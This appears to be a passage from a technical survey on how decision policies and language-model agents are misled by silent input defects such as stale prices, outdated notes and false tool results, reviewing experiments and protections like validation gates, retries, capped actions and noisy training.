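More search can do real harm if a few of the values are badly wrong. In an invented example, suppliers charge an average of €10 for a part, with a standard deviation of €0.50. One entry in a hundred in the buyer's price list is an expired offer of €5, and a supplier with an expired offer charges its normal price when the order arrives. A policy that picks the lowest listed price gets these results:

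| Suppliers compared | Chance that an expired offer wins | Average price paid, correct list | Average price paid, list with expired offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | €9.58 | €9.59 |
| 20 | 18% | €9.07 | €9.24 |
| 100 | 63% | €8.75 | €9.54 |

With a correct list, comparing 100 suppliers instead of 3 saves €0.83 per part. With the expired offers, it saves €0.05, and the buyer would do better to stop at about 20. The share of bad entries is 1% in every row, but a policy that compares more suppliers is more likely to find a bad entry and act on it.

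Errors that affect all options equally do not change which option looks best. If an outdated exchange rate makes every supplier look 5% cheaper, the buyer may order too much but will still choose the cheapest supplier.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves unreliable estimates further. Suppose options are worth zero on average, with a variance of 1. Option A's estimate is 3, with an error variance of 4, and option B's is 2, with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected values are $3/(1+4) = 0.6$ and $2/(1+0.25) = 1.6$, so B is the better choice. If all estimates were equally unreliable, the correction would lower them without changing their order.

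The buyer could use the same approach. Genuine prices almost never fall ten standard deviations below the average, so a policy that accounted for how prices usually vary would treat the €5 offer as an error.

### When the model has no clue to notice

Besanson's main experiment tested whether better language models detect false prices. The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the most expensive cost about 15 times as much to run as the cheapest. Each received the ordering formula but no instructions about data quality. An order counted as wrong if the false price raised its cost by at least 0.5%.

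False prices led to wrong orders in 60% of cases with Haiku and 62% with Fable. The difference of 1.25 percentage points has a 95% interval from −5.5 to 8.0, so the experiment found no clear trend. None of the models flagged a data problem, and words expressing doubt were no more common when the price was false.

A formula with no information about the model predicts nearly the same rates. It assumes that the agent places the best order for whatever price it sees, and calculates how often that order is wrong. Across 16 combinations of defect and defect rate, its predictions differed from the measured rates by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The remaining 40% or so of false prices therefore did no harm mostly because the errors were too small to matter, not because a model had caught them. With a stricter definition of a wrong order, the predicted rate falls as low as 33%.

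The result is weaker evidence about capability than the four models' prices suggest. Besanson deliberately withheld timestamps and other metadata, so a stale price looked exactly like a current one. No model, however capable, could have detected the difference, just as no test could separate drift from a real change in Klymenko's tank. The study is also a single-author working paper covering one task and one vendor's models, and a model's price is only a rough measure of its capability.

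One type of defect in the experiment left a visible clue, because each superseded price record stood beside the current one. The published comparison of the four models combines this defect with three others, which could hide a small improvement. However, the formula's predictions also held for superseded records at at least three of the four defect rates. If the agent saw both records, as Besanson's values-only checker did, it still acted on the old one.

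### Old notes beside current ones

In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied a case where the evidence was always in view. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the software may also copy over the first agent's notes, including conclusions that the first agent has since replaced.

In one of their tasks, the second agent sees purchases of $40 and $30 for groceries and $50, $25 and $40 for dining, and has to name the category with the higher total. A current note lists dining, while an old note, written before the later dining purchases, lists groceries. The agent can always find the answer by adding up the purchases.

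Hu and Ramachandran tested Qwen3 models of different sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B), the numbers that training adjusts. Each model answered from the evidence alone, then with the current note, and then with the current note and up to 32 copies of the old one. The table gives accuracy and the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy with evidence only | Gain from current note | Loss from 32 old notes | Net effect of both |
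|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 53% | 29.5 | 29.8 | −0.3 |
| 1.7B | 66% | 30.8 | 49.8 | −19.0 |
| 4B | 82% | 18.3 | 3.2 | +15.2 |
| 8B | 85% | 14.8 | 1.7 | +13.1 |

The larger models almost never chose the answer in the old notes, and a 14B model never did. The 1.7B model followed the old notes in half of all cases. The smallest model followed them nearly as often, but it was less accurate to begin with and gained as much accuracy from the current note as it lost from the old ones.

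The content of the old notes caused the harm. When Hu and Ramachandran replaced the notes with neutral text of the same length, the 1.7B model scored 33 points higher than with the evidence alone. The position of the notes also mattered. Old notes at the end of the text lowered this model's accuracy by 15 points in a smaller sample, but old notes at the start raised it by 14 points compared with the evidence alone.

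Hu and Ramachandran call the vulnerable range of models a "danger band", but there is only narrow evidence that medium-sized models are generally at the greatest risk. The 1.7B model's loss came entirely from the addition task, where it lost 38 points. It lost nothing on a counting task at normal difficulty. Counting tasks harmed both the 1B and 3B Llama models but mostly not the 8B model, which looks more like a threshold than a band. On two sets of real questions, larger models again relied less on old notes, but no model suffered a clear net loss.

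Accuracy on the task does not explain which models the notes harm. Hu and Ramachandran adjusted the difficulty of the counting task until models of different sizes were about equally accurate without notes. At about 86% accuracy, adding the notes lowered the 1.7B model's score by 9 points and raised the 4B model's by 14. At about 70%, the 1.7B model lost 12 points and the 8B model gained 27. The larger models handled conflict between notes better even when the task was as hard for them as for the smaller model. This advantage had limits, since the 8B Llama model lost 14 points on a difficult addition task.

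A builder therefore cannot use a simple accuracy threshold to decide which models should receive the notes. A threshold that raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the original tasks lowered it by 5.4 points on one of the sets of real questions. Passing on only the current note gave an average accuracy of 94.8%, compared with 73.7% for passing on all of them, but the experimenters already knew which note was current.

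The most revealing test removed the current note and left the old ones beside the evidence:

| Model | Accuracy with evidence only | Accuracy with evidence and old notes | Followed the old notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 55% | 22% | 69% |
| 1.7B | 64% | 1% | 97% |
| 4B | 85% | 10% | 90% |
| 8B | 84% | 6% | 94% |

The 4B and 8B models could usually answer correctly from the evidence, but they stopped relying on it when every note they saw gave the old answer. In the earlier test, they avoided the old answer by comparing two notes and choosing the current one, which does not show that they checked either note against the purchases.

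The conditions were demanding because the old note appeared 32 times and the models had to answer directly in at most 40 tokens, which left little room to redo the addition. In the test with both kinds of note, however, written reasoning did not help the 1.7B model, which lost 17 points with it and 15 without it. All these models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Larger models and false tool results

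The main results of the overreliance study by Yang and colleagues include six pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the same family, each tested with all three tools. The larger model adopted false values less often in 16 of the 18 comparisons. On average, its adoption rate was 7 percentage points lower for search, 15 for the sub-agent and 10 for code (calculated from their results).

Larger models know more, so they have more chances to recognise a false answer. But most of their advantage remains when each model is judged only on the questions it could answer without the tool. On this measure, the larger model gave up correct answers less often in 15 of the 18 comparisons, although the two models in each pair were not judged on the same set of questions.

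The exceptions show that size alone guarantees nothing. GPT-OSS-120B adopted 58.0% of the false arithmetic results, slightly more than the 54.6% for the version with 20 billion parameters. Differences between families were much greater than this. Three models could each solve 93% or 94% of the arithmetic problems without help, but their adoption rates were far apart:

| Model | Correct without the tool | False results adopted |
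|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 93.0% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% |

A model that is good at arithmetic can check a result, but how often it does so seems to depend on its training. These three models are almost equally accurate when the tool works, so that measure would give a builder little basis for choosing among them.

Yang and colleagues also tested four models closer to the frontier, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on 90 search questions. These models adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the false answers, compared with an average of 68.0% for the 14 models in the main test, though the smaller sample makes their rates uncertain by about 10 points either way. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper type of model, adopted 41.1% on the full set.

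### Does reasoning make models more confident in bad data?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentNoiseBench* that a model that reasons at length can explain away a false value instead of rejecting it. They tested more than twenty models on customer-service tasks, everyday errands and questions that required several searches. They used a language model to alter either the user's requests or the tools' replies while keeping each task solvable. These changes lowered success by an average of 20.8%.

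Wang and colleagues report that models that write out their reasoning were less robust in most scenarios. When they read the transcripts, they found that these models often mistook false information for an important signal and built a long, careful-looking argument around it. They suggest that training on clean data causes this, but they do not say how often it happened.

Their published scores do not support the claim that reasoning makes faulty tool replies more harmful. Eight models appear both with and without written reasoning. On the customer-service tasks, six of the eight lost a smaller share of their success when they reasoned, and the average loss was 33% with reasoning and 37% without. Across all three sets of tasks, the relative loss was smaller with reasoning in 16 of 24 comparisons, larger in 7 and the same in 1 (all calculated from the published scores). Many of these differences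 are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they do not show that reasoning protects a model either.

Qwen3-Max shows how the choice of measure affects the verdict:

| Qwen3-Max on customer-service tasks | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Success with correct replies | 57% | 87% |
| Success with faulty replies | 34% | 56% |
| Loss in percentage points | 23 | 31 |
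| Loss as a share of original success | 40% | 36% |

The reasoning version lost more points because it started from a higher success rate. Anyone who needed the work done would choose it whether or not the tools were faulty. Even with faulty tools, all eight models succeeded at least as often on these tasks with reasoning as without it.

Some of the faulty replies in this test were visible failures, such as an unavailable service, and these did the most damage. The scores therefore cannot show how reasoning affects the damage done by silent defects alone.

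Yang and colleagues tested only false values that looked like normal results. Both of their Qwen models adopted fewer of these values with reasoning than without it, for all three tools. The larger model's adoption rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7% in search and from 37.9% to 19.2% in arithmetic.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports the opposite, that more computation while answering led to worse results when the input contained distractors, such as irrelevant material placed beside the useful information. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to be distracted by irrelevant text, and also more chances to check a specific number against what it learned in training. No experiment has yet tested both distractors and wrong numbers on the same models with the same amounts of reasoning.

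### What the models had in view

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the results are arranged by the evidence that could have exposed the defect:

| Evidence against the false value | Test | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Besanson's stale prices | None found |
| A current note that contradicts it | Hu and Ramachandran, both notes | Large: models from 4B up almost never followed the old note |
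| The model's own knowledge or arithmetic | Yang and colleagues | Usually moderate, with great differences between families |
| Raw data that the model must work through | Hu and Ramachandran, old notes only | None: all four models followed the old notes |

A model needs evidence in view to notice a silent defect, but having that evidence is not enough. Models did best when another statement openly contradicted the false one and they only had to choose between the two. They did much worse when they first had to work out the contradicting answer themselves. Some Qwen models did work out the right sum but still reported the wrong one.

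This ordering is an interpretation of separate experiments that used different models, tasks and numbers of false statements. The last row is the least certain, because the small models in that test had little room to calculate. Stronger models with time to reason might use raw data much better. The first row is the most certain because it follows from the task's design and would hold for any model.

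### Weighing accuracy against noticing

The newsvendor example can show how much noticing would have to improve to make up for greater responsiveness. Suppose the shop with the optimal rule detects a share $d$ of stale costs and orders 100 units whenever it does. With a share $s$ of stale costs and no false alarms, its average loss is

$$s\,\big[10.1\,(1-d) + 2.5\,d\big].$$

If more than a quarter of its costs are stale and it detects none of them, this shop does worse than the one that always orders 100. The break-even share rises to 40% if it detects half of the stale costs, and to 77% if it detects 90% of them.

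Rejecting suspect data can also lose money. Suppose only 1% of costs are stale, and the shop detects all of them but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. The shop loses €2.5 each time it rejects a cost, whether stale or correct, so its average loss is €0.15 per order. If it accepted every cost, it would lose €0.10 per order. When 1% of costs are stale, even perfect detection saves money only if the shop rejects fewer than about 3% of the correct costs.

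## Choosing protections

A rule that rejects suspect data helps only if it rejects few good values, so a builder should start with the protections that need the fewest resources and make the fewest mistakes. The usual order is to check each input before the policy acts, then have the policy look for confirmation, then limit how far one input can move the action, and finally train the policy on bad data. Each protection misses some defects, and the builder must also decide what the system does when a check fails.

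### Checking inputs before the policy acts

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argued that errors in input data can cancel the benefits of a better algorithm, so engineers should treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithm. According to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Google used the paper's methods to check petabytes of data a day and released the software for anyone to use.

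The software compares statistics of the incoming data with a schema, a written description of what each input should look like. For example, TensorFlow's list of detectable anomalies includes a yes-or-no input, stored as a whole number, whose largest value is above 1. A builder can write similar rules for a price list:

| Rule | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every item has exactly one price, and it is a number | Any wrong number |
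| Range | The price is between €1 and €100 | Wrong prices within the range |
| Unit | The price is less than three times the last accepted price and more than a third of it | Smaller errors, and new items with no earlier price |
| Freshness | The supplier confirmed the price in the last 30 days | Old prices with new timestamps |

Checks on statistics for a whole batch of data can miss single bad records. A unit error that multiplies all 10,000 prices in a list by 12 raises the average price twelvefold, but the same error in one price of average size raises it by only 0.11%, too little to trigger any sensible alarm. The unit rule in the table catches both errors because it compares each price with its own history.

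Range and unit rules let small errors through, but in many problems small errors do little harm. Suppose the shop that uses the order-quantity formula rejects any demand figure that is more than double or less than half the last accepted one. The errors that pass raise ordering and holding costs by at most 6%, compared with 88% for confusing units with dozens. The rule gives less protection when the shop is deciding when to reorder. A demand figure just above half the true one would pass, and the shop would still lose about a tenth of its sales by ordering too late. A large error can also pass the rule in steps, since three accepted increases of 90% multiply a figure by almost seven.

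The right freshness limit depends on how fast the value changes and what the policy would do without it. The newsvendor shop, for example, orders 100 units if it ignores the recorded cost. If the true cost typically moves by €0.10 a day in random directions, the recorded cost will be off by about €1 after 100 days. Acting on a cost that is off by €1 loses the shop about €2.5, the same as it loses by ignoring the recorded cost, so the limit should be about 100 days. If the cost moves by €0.20 a day, the limit falls to 25 days.

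### What a metadata gate catches

Besanson's metadata checker is a gate, a program that inspects each record just before the agent acts on it. Its six rules set a maximum age, require a record of where the value came from, allow only one current master record, compare sources, check the schema and look for missing fields. When a record fails, the gate can block the action, give the agent less freedom, refer the case to a person, or substitute a known good value from a separate store. The gate never writes to the source data, so its mistakes cannot corrupt them.

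Besanson tested the gate and the values-only checker on 100 defective episodes of each type:

| Defect | Caught by values-only checker | Caught by gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stale price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed schema | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Superseded master record | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction between sources | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate supplier with conflicting terms | 0% | 0% |
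| Silent unit change | 0% | 0% |
| Plausible outlier | 0% | 0% |

The gate caught five of the eight types of defect but saved no money overall. Besanson measured recovery, the share of defect losses that the gate prevented, at −0.04. This small negative value doesn't show that the gate did harm, because individual losses depend on random demand. Unit changes accounted for 83% of the loss that better data could have prevented, and the gate had no rule for them. Without unit changes, recovery was 0.62. A builder should estimate what each defect costs, as well as how often it occurs, before deciding which rules to write.

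Even the success with stale prices is less certain than the detection rate suggests. The average loss from a stale price fell from $134 to about zero with the gate, but the 95% interval for the $134 ran from −$32 to $305, so the experiment can't establish that stale prices cost anything in this task. The gate also never blocked an order based on correct data, so the experiment didn't measure the cost of false alarms.

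Some of the benefit came simply from replacing values often. In episodes where a defect cost money, the gate recovered 27% of the loss, while a program that made the same number of replacements at random recovered 16%.

A metadata gate also depends on the quality of the metadata. When Besanson degraded all the metadata, detection of the defect types the gate was meant to cover fell from 83% to 67%. The fall was uneven, and was largest for stale prices, because the gate cannot calculate a price's age without a timestamp. Losing one defect type out of six would account for the whole fall (calculated). A gate can treat a missing timestamp as a failed check, but a false timestamp is harder to deal with, since a stuck sensor that stamps its old reading with the current time will pass every freshness rule.

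### Telling the agent to check

Some false values pass every rule, but a language-model agent may have other evidence against them. Yang and colleagues gave six models one of three instructions. One told the agent to compare tool results with its own knowledge and the limits of the task, another told it to investigate conflicting results with more tool calls, and the third told it to report conflicts to the user. The table gives accuracy when the tool was right and the adoption rate when it was wrong:

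| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Report conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code execution, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code execution, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

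Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, but it doesn't solve most of the problem. Even with the most effective instruction for each tool, agents adopted between 29% and 68% of the false values.

The instruction to compare reduced adoption most in search, by 7.8 percentage points, but it also made agents doubt good results and lowered their accuracy by 3.3 points. If avoiding a false answer is worth as much as giving a correct one, this instruction is worth using only when more than about 30% of searches return false values (calculated). The instruction to verify is safer because it reduced adoption for all three tools and lowered accuracy by a fraction of a point at most.

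A tool can also return a reliability rating with its result. Yang and colleagues attached labels to false search results and instructed the agents to consider them. The agents adopted 70.3% of the results labelled "Low" reliability and 74.9% of those labelled "High". They still adopted 71.5% of the results with a reliability score of 0.10. Naming the source made even less difference, with adoption rates of 72.2% for Reuters and 71.1% for X.

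These labels had a weak effect even though the experimenters knew that every result was false. When software has identified a value as unreliable, withholding it usually works better than labelling it and letting the model decide whether to use it.

### Changing the model

Yang and colleagues also trained three models to resist false search results. Showing them examples of successful resistance made two of the three less resistant. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, adopted 78.6% of false results afterwards, up from 68.8%, and its accuracy with true results fell from 94.5% to 85.6%.

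Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, worked slightly better. It lowered adoption in all three models, by 1.1 to 4.7 points, but also lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers preserved accuracy but reduced adoption in only one model. None of these standard training methods is a ready solution, though larger training runs might do better.

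The last method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity as it writes its answer. The researchers measured the average difference between a model's activity after false and true arithmetic results, then added a multiple of this difference. A small amount of steering made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false results and answer more accurately, with no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. The other two models also adopted fewer false results, but their accuracy did not improve in the same way. The strongest setting made all three less accurate even with true results. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

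### When a second look helps

An ordinary second attempt can work as well as an instruction to check. The tests in *When Tools Silently Lie* included a comparison of four methods on 118 tasks, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. In each faulty run, the testers altered only the first suitable tool return:

| Method | What the second attempt receives | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | – | 89% | 17 seconds |
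| Ordinary second attempt | The task | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Instructed check | The task and the first answer, as a claim to verify | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Instructed check with a list | The same, plus a list of things to check, such as units and dates | 97% | 40 seconds |

The instructed check may have done worse because the first answer influenced the second attempt, but part of the gap seems to come from the scoring. On a sample of 20 tasks, the instructed check scored 80% with the scoring program and 100% with human reviewers, the same as the ordinary retry. The comparison gives no reason to prefer an instructed check, but it does not prove that an ordinary retry is better.

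Both methods benefited because the fault had disappeared before they read the data again. A retry works well for a temporary fault, such as one garbled reply, but it roughly doubles the waiting time. If the master table itself is wrong, a retry returns the same wrong value, as in the fully corrupted runs of the smaller experiment on public tables.

How much agreement proves depends on how many faults the two sources share. Suppose 5% of values are false, and a second source is always right except when it has the same fault as the first. If the second source shares a fraction $c$ of the first one's faults, the chance that a value is false even though both sources agree is

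$$\frac{0.05\,c}{0.95 + 0.05\,c}.$$

| Faults shared | Chance that an agreed value is false |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| All | 5% |

A second query to the same database belongs in the last row. It takes time and does not reduce the chance of error, but the agent can now describe the value as verified. Checking a price on two websites is hardly better if both copy it from the same supplier's feed. A physical stock count shares almost no sources of error with the stock record, though it costs far more than a query.

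### Limiting how far one input can move the action

Limiting the policy's response works even when no check detects the defect. The simplest limit is a cap on the action. If the supplier's software reads an order for 300 units as 300 dozen, the shop's cost rises to about six times the minimum. If the supplier's system won't ship more than double the shop's usual order, an oversized order can raise the cost to at most 1.25 times the minimum. The cap also limits the cost of errors that arise after the policy decides, which input checks miss. But it also blocks genuine large orders until somebody approves them.

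A cap can be hard to set when a policy relies on a forecast of unknown quality. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) describes rules that benefit from a good prediction and limit the damage from a bad one, while requiring no estimate of how often the prediction is wrong.

The main example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for $b$ units, but does not know how many days the skiing will last. With perfect foresight, the skier would buy on the first day if there were at least $b$ days of skiing and otherwise rent throughout. Without any forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for $b-1$ days and buy on day $b$, which costs at most twice as much as acting with perfect foresight. A system faces the same choice when it must decide between a small recurring cost and a large single one, such as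 keeping an idle server running or shutting it down and having to restart it later.

Now suppose the skier has a forecast. Trusting it completely gives the lowest cost when it is right, but there is no limit on the loss when it is wrong. If the forecast says 20 days and the skiing goes on for years, the skier rents forever. Kumar and colleagues therefore use a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

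- If the forecast is at least $b$ days, buy on day $\lambda b$.
- If it is shorter, rent for longer than usual and buy on day $b/\lambda$.

Both days are rounded up. The cost is at most $1+\lambda$ times the cost with perfect foresight when the forecast is right, and at most $1+1/\lambda$ times when it is wrong. With $b = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200, and the two limits are 1.5 and 3:

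| Actual days | Forecast | Perfect foresight | Full trust | $\lambda = 0.5$ | Forecast ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 149 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 299 | 199 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 149 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the first row, the forecast was right, but the skier still pays 49 units in rent before buying, as protection against a forecast that is too long. The second row shows the protection against a forecast that is too short.

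Smaller values of $\lambda$ mean more trust in the forecast. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 1.1 for a perfect forecast and 11 for a terrible one. With $\lambda = 1$, the skier buys on day 100 whatever the forecast. Between a perfect forecast and a terrible one, the limit rises gradually with the size of the error.

The guarantee holds whatever the error rate, but someone who knows the rate can choose a better rule. Suppose every season lasts 1,000 days and every wrong forecast is 20 days. Of the three rules, fully trusting the forecast then has the lowest average cost if fewer than 6.5% of forecasts are wrong. The rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ is best between 6.5% and a third, and ignoring the forecast is best above a third (calculated).

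Choosing the purchase day at random improves the guarantee. For $b = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the average cost is at most 1.27 times the cost with perfect foresight when the forecast is right and 2.61 times when it is wrong (calculated from Kumar and colleagues' formulas). Researchers have since extended the approach to other problems. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) lists work on caching and scheduling.

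These rules rely on an input that the forecaster does not supply. The skier always knows how many days have passed, and the rule eventually uses this count to override a bad forecast. An autoscaler could use its own count of idle minutes in the same way, but the guarantee would no longer hold if the count came from the same faulty feed as the forecast. Each type of decision also needs its own rule and proof, so a builder cannot just add $\lambda$ to a trained network. For policies that act repeatedly on a noisy number, it's often easier to scale down the response or, when many decisions share an old signal, to weight that signal by its age.

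### A price signal that may be worthless

A seller setting a price can sometimes get a better compromise because the buyer knows more about the signal than the seller does. Tang, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals*, studied a seller who offers one item to one buyer. The seller receives a signal, perhaps from a language model, of what the item is worth to this buyer. The signal is either exactly right or a random draw from the values of all possible buyers, and the seller does not know which.

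Let $C$ be the share of the buyer's value that the seller is guaranteed to earn when the signal is right, and $R$ the share of the best no-signal revenue guaranteed when it is wrong. The simplest approach is to charge the signalled value some of the time and the best no-signal price the rest of the time. This can guarantee any combination with $C + R \le 1$, such as $C = R = 1/2$.

Tang and colleagues proved that a seller who keeps the signal secret can guarantee about 0.822 of each. A seller can also guarantee $C = 1$ together with $R = 0.5$ by setting a default price and offering a discount to a buyer who guesses the secret signal. A buyer who knows that the signal is right can guess it, because it equals her own valuation. If the signal is wrong, she doesn't know what it is and normally has to decide whether to pay the default price.

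The result depends on the buyer knowing whether the signal is reliable. Tang and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that buyers often know how much data they have shared. Most upstream inputs describe objects, such as shelves or water tanks, that can't know whether their sensors are reliable. For those inputs, the trade-off with $C + R \le 1$ is a better guide to what simple mixing can achieve.

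### Training on defective inputs

A policy can learn to cope with bad inputs if its training contains them. Robotics engineers use domain randomisation, in which a simulator varies conditions such as friction and sensor noise so that the policy is less likely to meet unfamiliar conditions in the real world. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents by training them on both clean and altered tool-use runs.

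In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models on tasks with unclear user requests and faulty tools. The tools could return errors, cut-off replies, misleading information or irrelevant details. The model made 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with faults. Training started without faults. Whenever the success rate with faults came within five percentage points of the rate without them, the program made the faults more common and more severe.

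The table gives average success over six kinds of task, such as customer service for an airline and food delivery (calculated from the published scores):

| Training | 8B model, clean | 8B model, faulty | 32B model, clean | 32B model, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.3% | 14.9% | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Clean tasks only | 28.6% | 22.1% | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Clean and faulty tasks | 29.9% | 25.9% | 37.7% | 32.1% |

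Adding faults during training raised success by 3.8 and 4.7 points on faulty tasks and slightly on clean ones. The gap in success between clean and faulty tasks shrank by more than a third.

Training with too many faults can make a policy perform worse than training with none. When Chen and colleagues put faults into every training attempt, the smaller model's success rate on faulty delivery tasks was 13.3%, compared with 16.0% after fault-free training and 21.5% with the full method. On clean delivery tasks, it was 14.8%, compared with 21.3% after fault-free training.

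*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit. The researchers trained a 3B model with tool calls that sometimes failed at random and returned an error message, then tested it on clean tasks. Its performance stayed fairly stable with failure rates up to 5% but clearly declined at 10%. Over a run of 20 calls, a 5% failure rate per call gives a 64% chance of at least one failure, and a 10% rate gives an 88% chance.

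Neither experiment isolates silent defects. Chen and colleagues used noise that mixed misleading replies with visible errors, and they tested on a benchmark that some of them had built and that contains similar kinds of noise. On faulty retail tasks, their trained model made 11.4 tool calls, compared with 13.7 for the model trained on clean tasks, so it does not seem to have learned to check more. When Yang and colleagues trained models specifically on plausible false values, the gains were small.

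If nothing in the input shows which values are defective, training can at most make the policy respond less to that input. Training with a realistic defect rate is then safer than training with an exaggerated one, which makes the response too weak. Suppose a policy trains on data in which 30% of the values are false and learns to respond 70% as strongly. If only 2% are false in deployment, its average loss is about three times that of a policy that responds at full strength to every value.

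Training protects against some defects better than others. If readings are correct but late, the main remedy is to give the policy its own recent actions as an extra input. One option for a noisy camera is to restore the image, which requires no retraining.

### Deciding what follows an alarm

After a check rejects a value, the system can try another source, hold its last action, use a default or ask a person.

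Holding the last action suits slow processes, but it needs a time limit. In Klymenko's simulated tank, for example, the water level can change by up to 0.075 cm a second. If the level is 30 cm below the rim when the sensor fails, the pump can safely keep its setting for 400 seconds. After ten minutes, the level could have risen by 45 cm.

A default action needs no current data, but it must be a sensible choice without them, like the newsvendor shop's fixed order of 100 units. Other software must also be able to tell that it is a default. In the Cloudflare outage, the bot score of zero looked like a genuine score, so customers' blocking rules acted on it.

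The builder should test the fallback against the same input defects as the policy, because a fallback that reads the same faulty input offers little protection. For example, an operator who switches from the learned Rossi autoscaler to the simple threshold rule whenever readings arrive late would be switching to the one that performed far worse under lag.

Language-model agents usually fall back on the model's own knowledge, which is much more useful for some models than for others. On the multi-step questions used by Zhang and colleagues, rejecting all misleading evidence would restore most of GPT-4o's score. It would raise Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 0.1 to 2.9, because Llama could answer almost none of the questions without evidence. Llama scored 39.1 with true evidence, so looking for another source would help it far more than relying on its own knowledge.

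Failure can be predicted early even where the fallback is poor. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict failure from the first search and its result, using clues such as how many words the question and result shared. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance. An agent could use this warning to search elsewhere before it builds on the first result.

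Asking a person makes sense when the answer is worth more than the person's time. Let $q$ be the chance that an alarm is right. In the newsvendor example, acting on a flagged cost loses €10.1$q$ on average and ordering the default 100 units loses €2.5, so the default is better when $q$ is above 25%. If an employee can find the true cost for €1.50, asking is better than the default at any $q$, and better than acting on the flagged cost when $q$ is above 15%.

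People can handle only a limited number of alarms. If each of 20 feeds raised false alarms as often as Klymenko's detectors did on industrial recordings, an operator would receive 72 an hour and would probably start to ignore them. Grouping alarms by source helps when one bad table affects thousands of orders, because a person can then correct the table once.

### Matching defects to protections

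| Defect | Protection to try first | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stale value with a correct timestamp | Freshness rule in a metadata gate | The timestamp is missing or false |
| Frozen value with a new timestamp | Second sensor with a different cause of error | Both sensors share the fault |
| Known delay in readings | Recent actions added to the policy's input | Delays vary and readings carry no timestamp |
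| Old signal shared by many decisions | Weighting the signal by its age | The estimate of its age or of arriving traffic is wrong |
| Missing value | Last action with a time limit, or a tested default | The world changes faster than expected |
| Unit change | Comparison with the last accepted value, and a cap on the action | The item has no history, or a large change is real |
| Plausible outlier | Independent source, with a person for expensive decisions | No independent source exists |
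| Superseded record or note | Rule that passes on only the current version | The software cannot tell which version is current |
| Temporary false tool return | Ordinary second attempt | The fault persists |
| Forecast of unknown quality | Limited trust, as in the ski-rental rule | The policy has no reliable observation of its own |
| Noisy images | Image restoration, or training on a mixture of clean and noisy inputs | The fault leaves the image sharp, or training contains too much noise |
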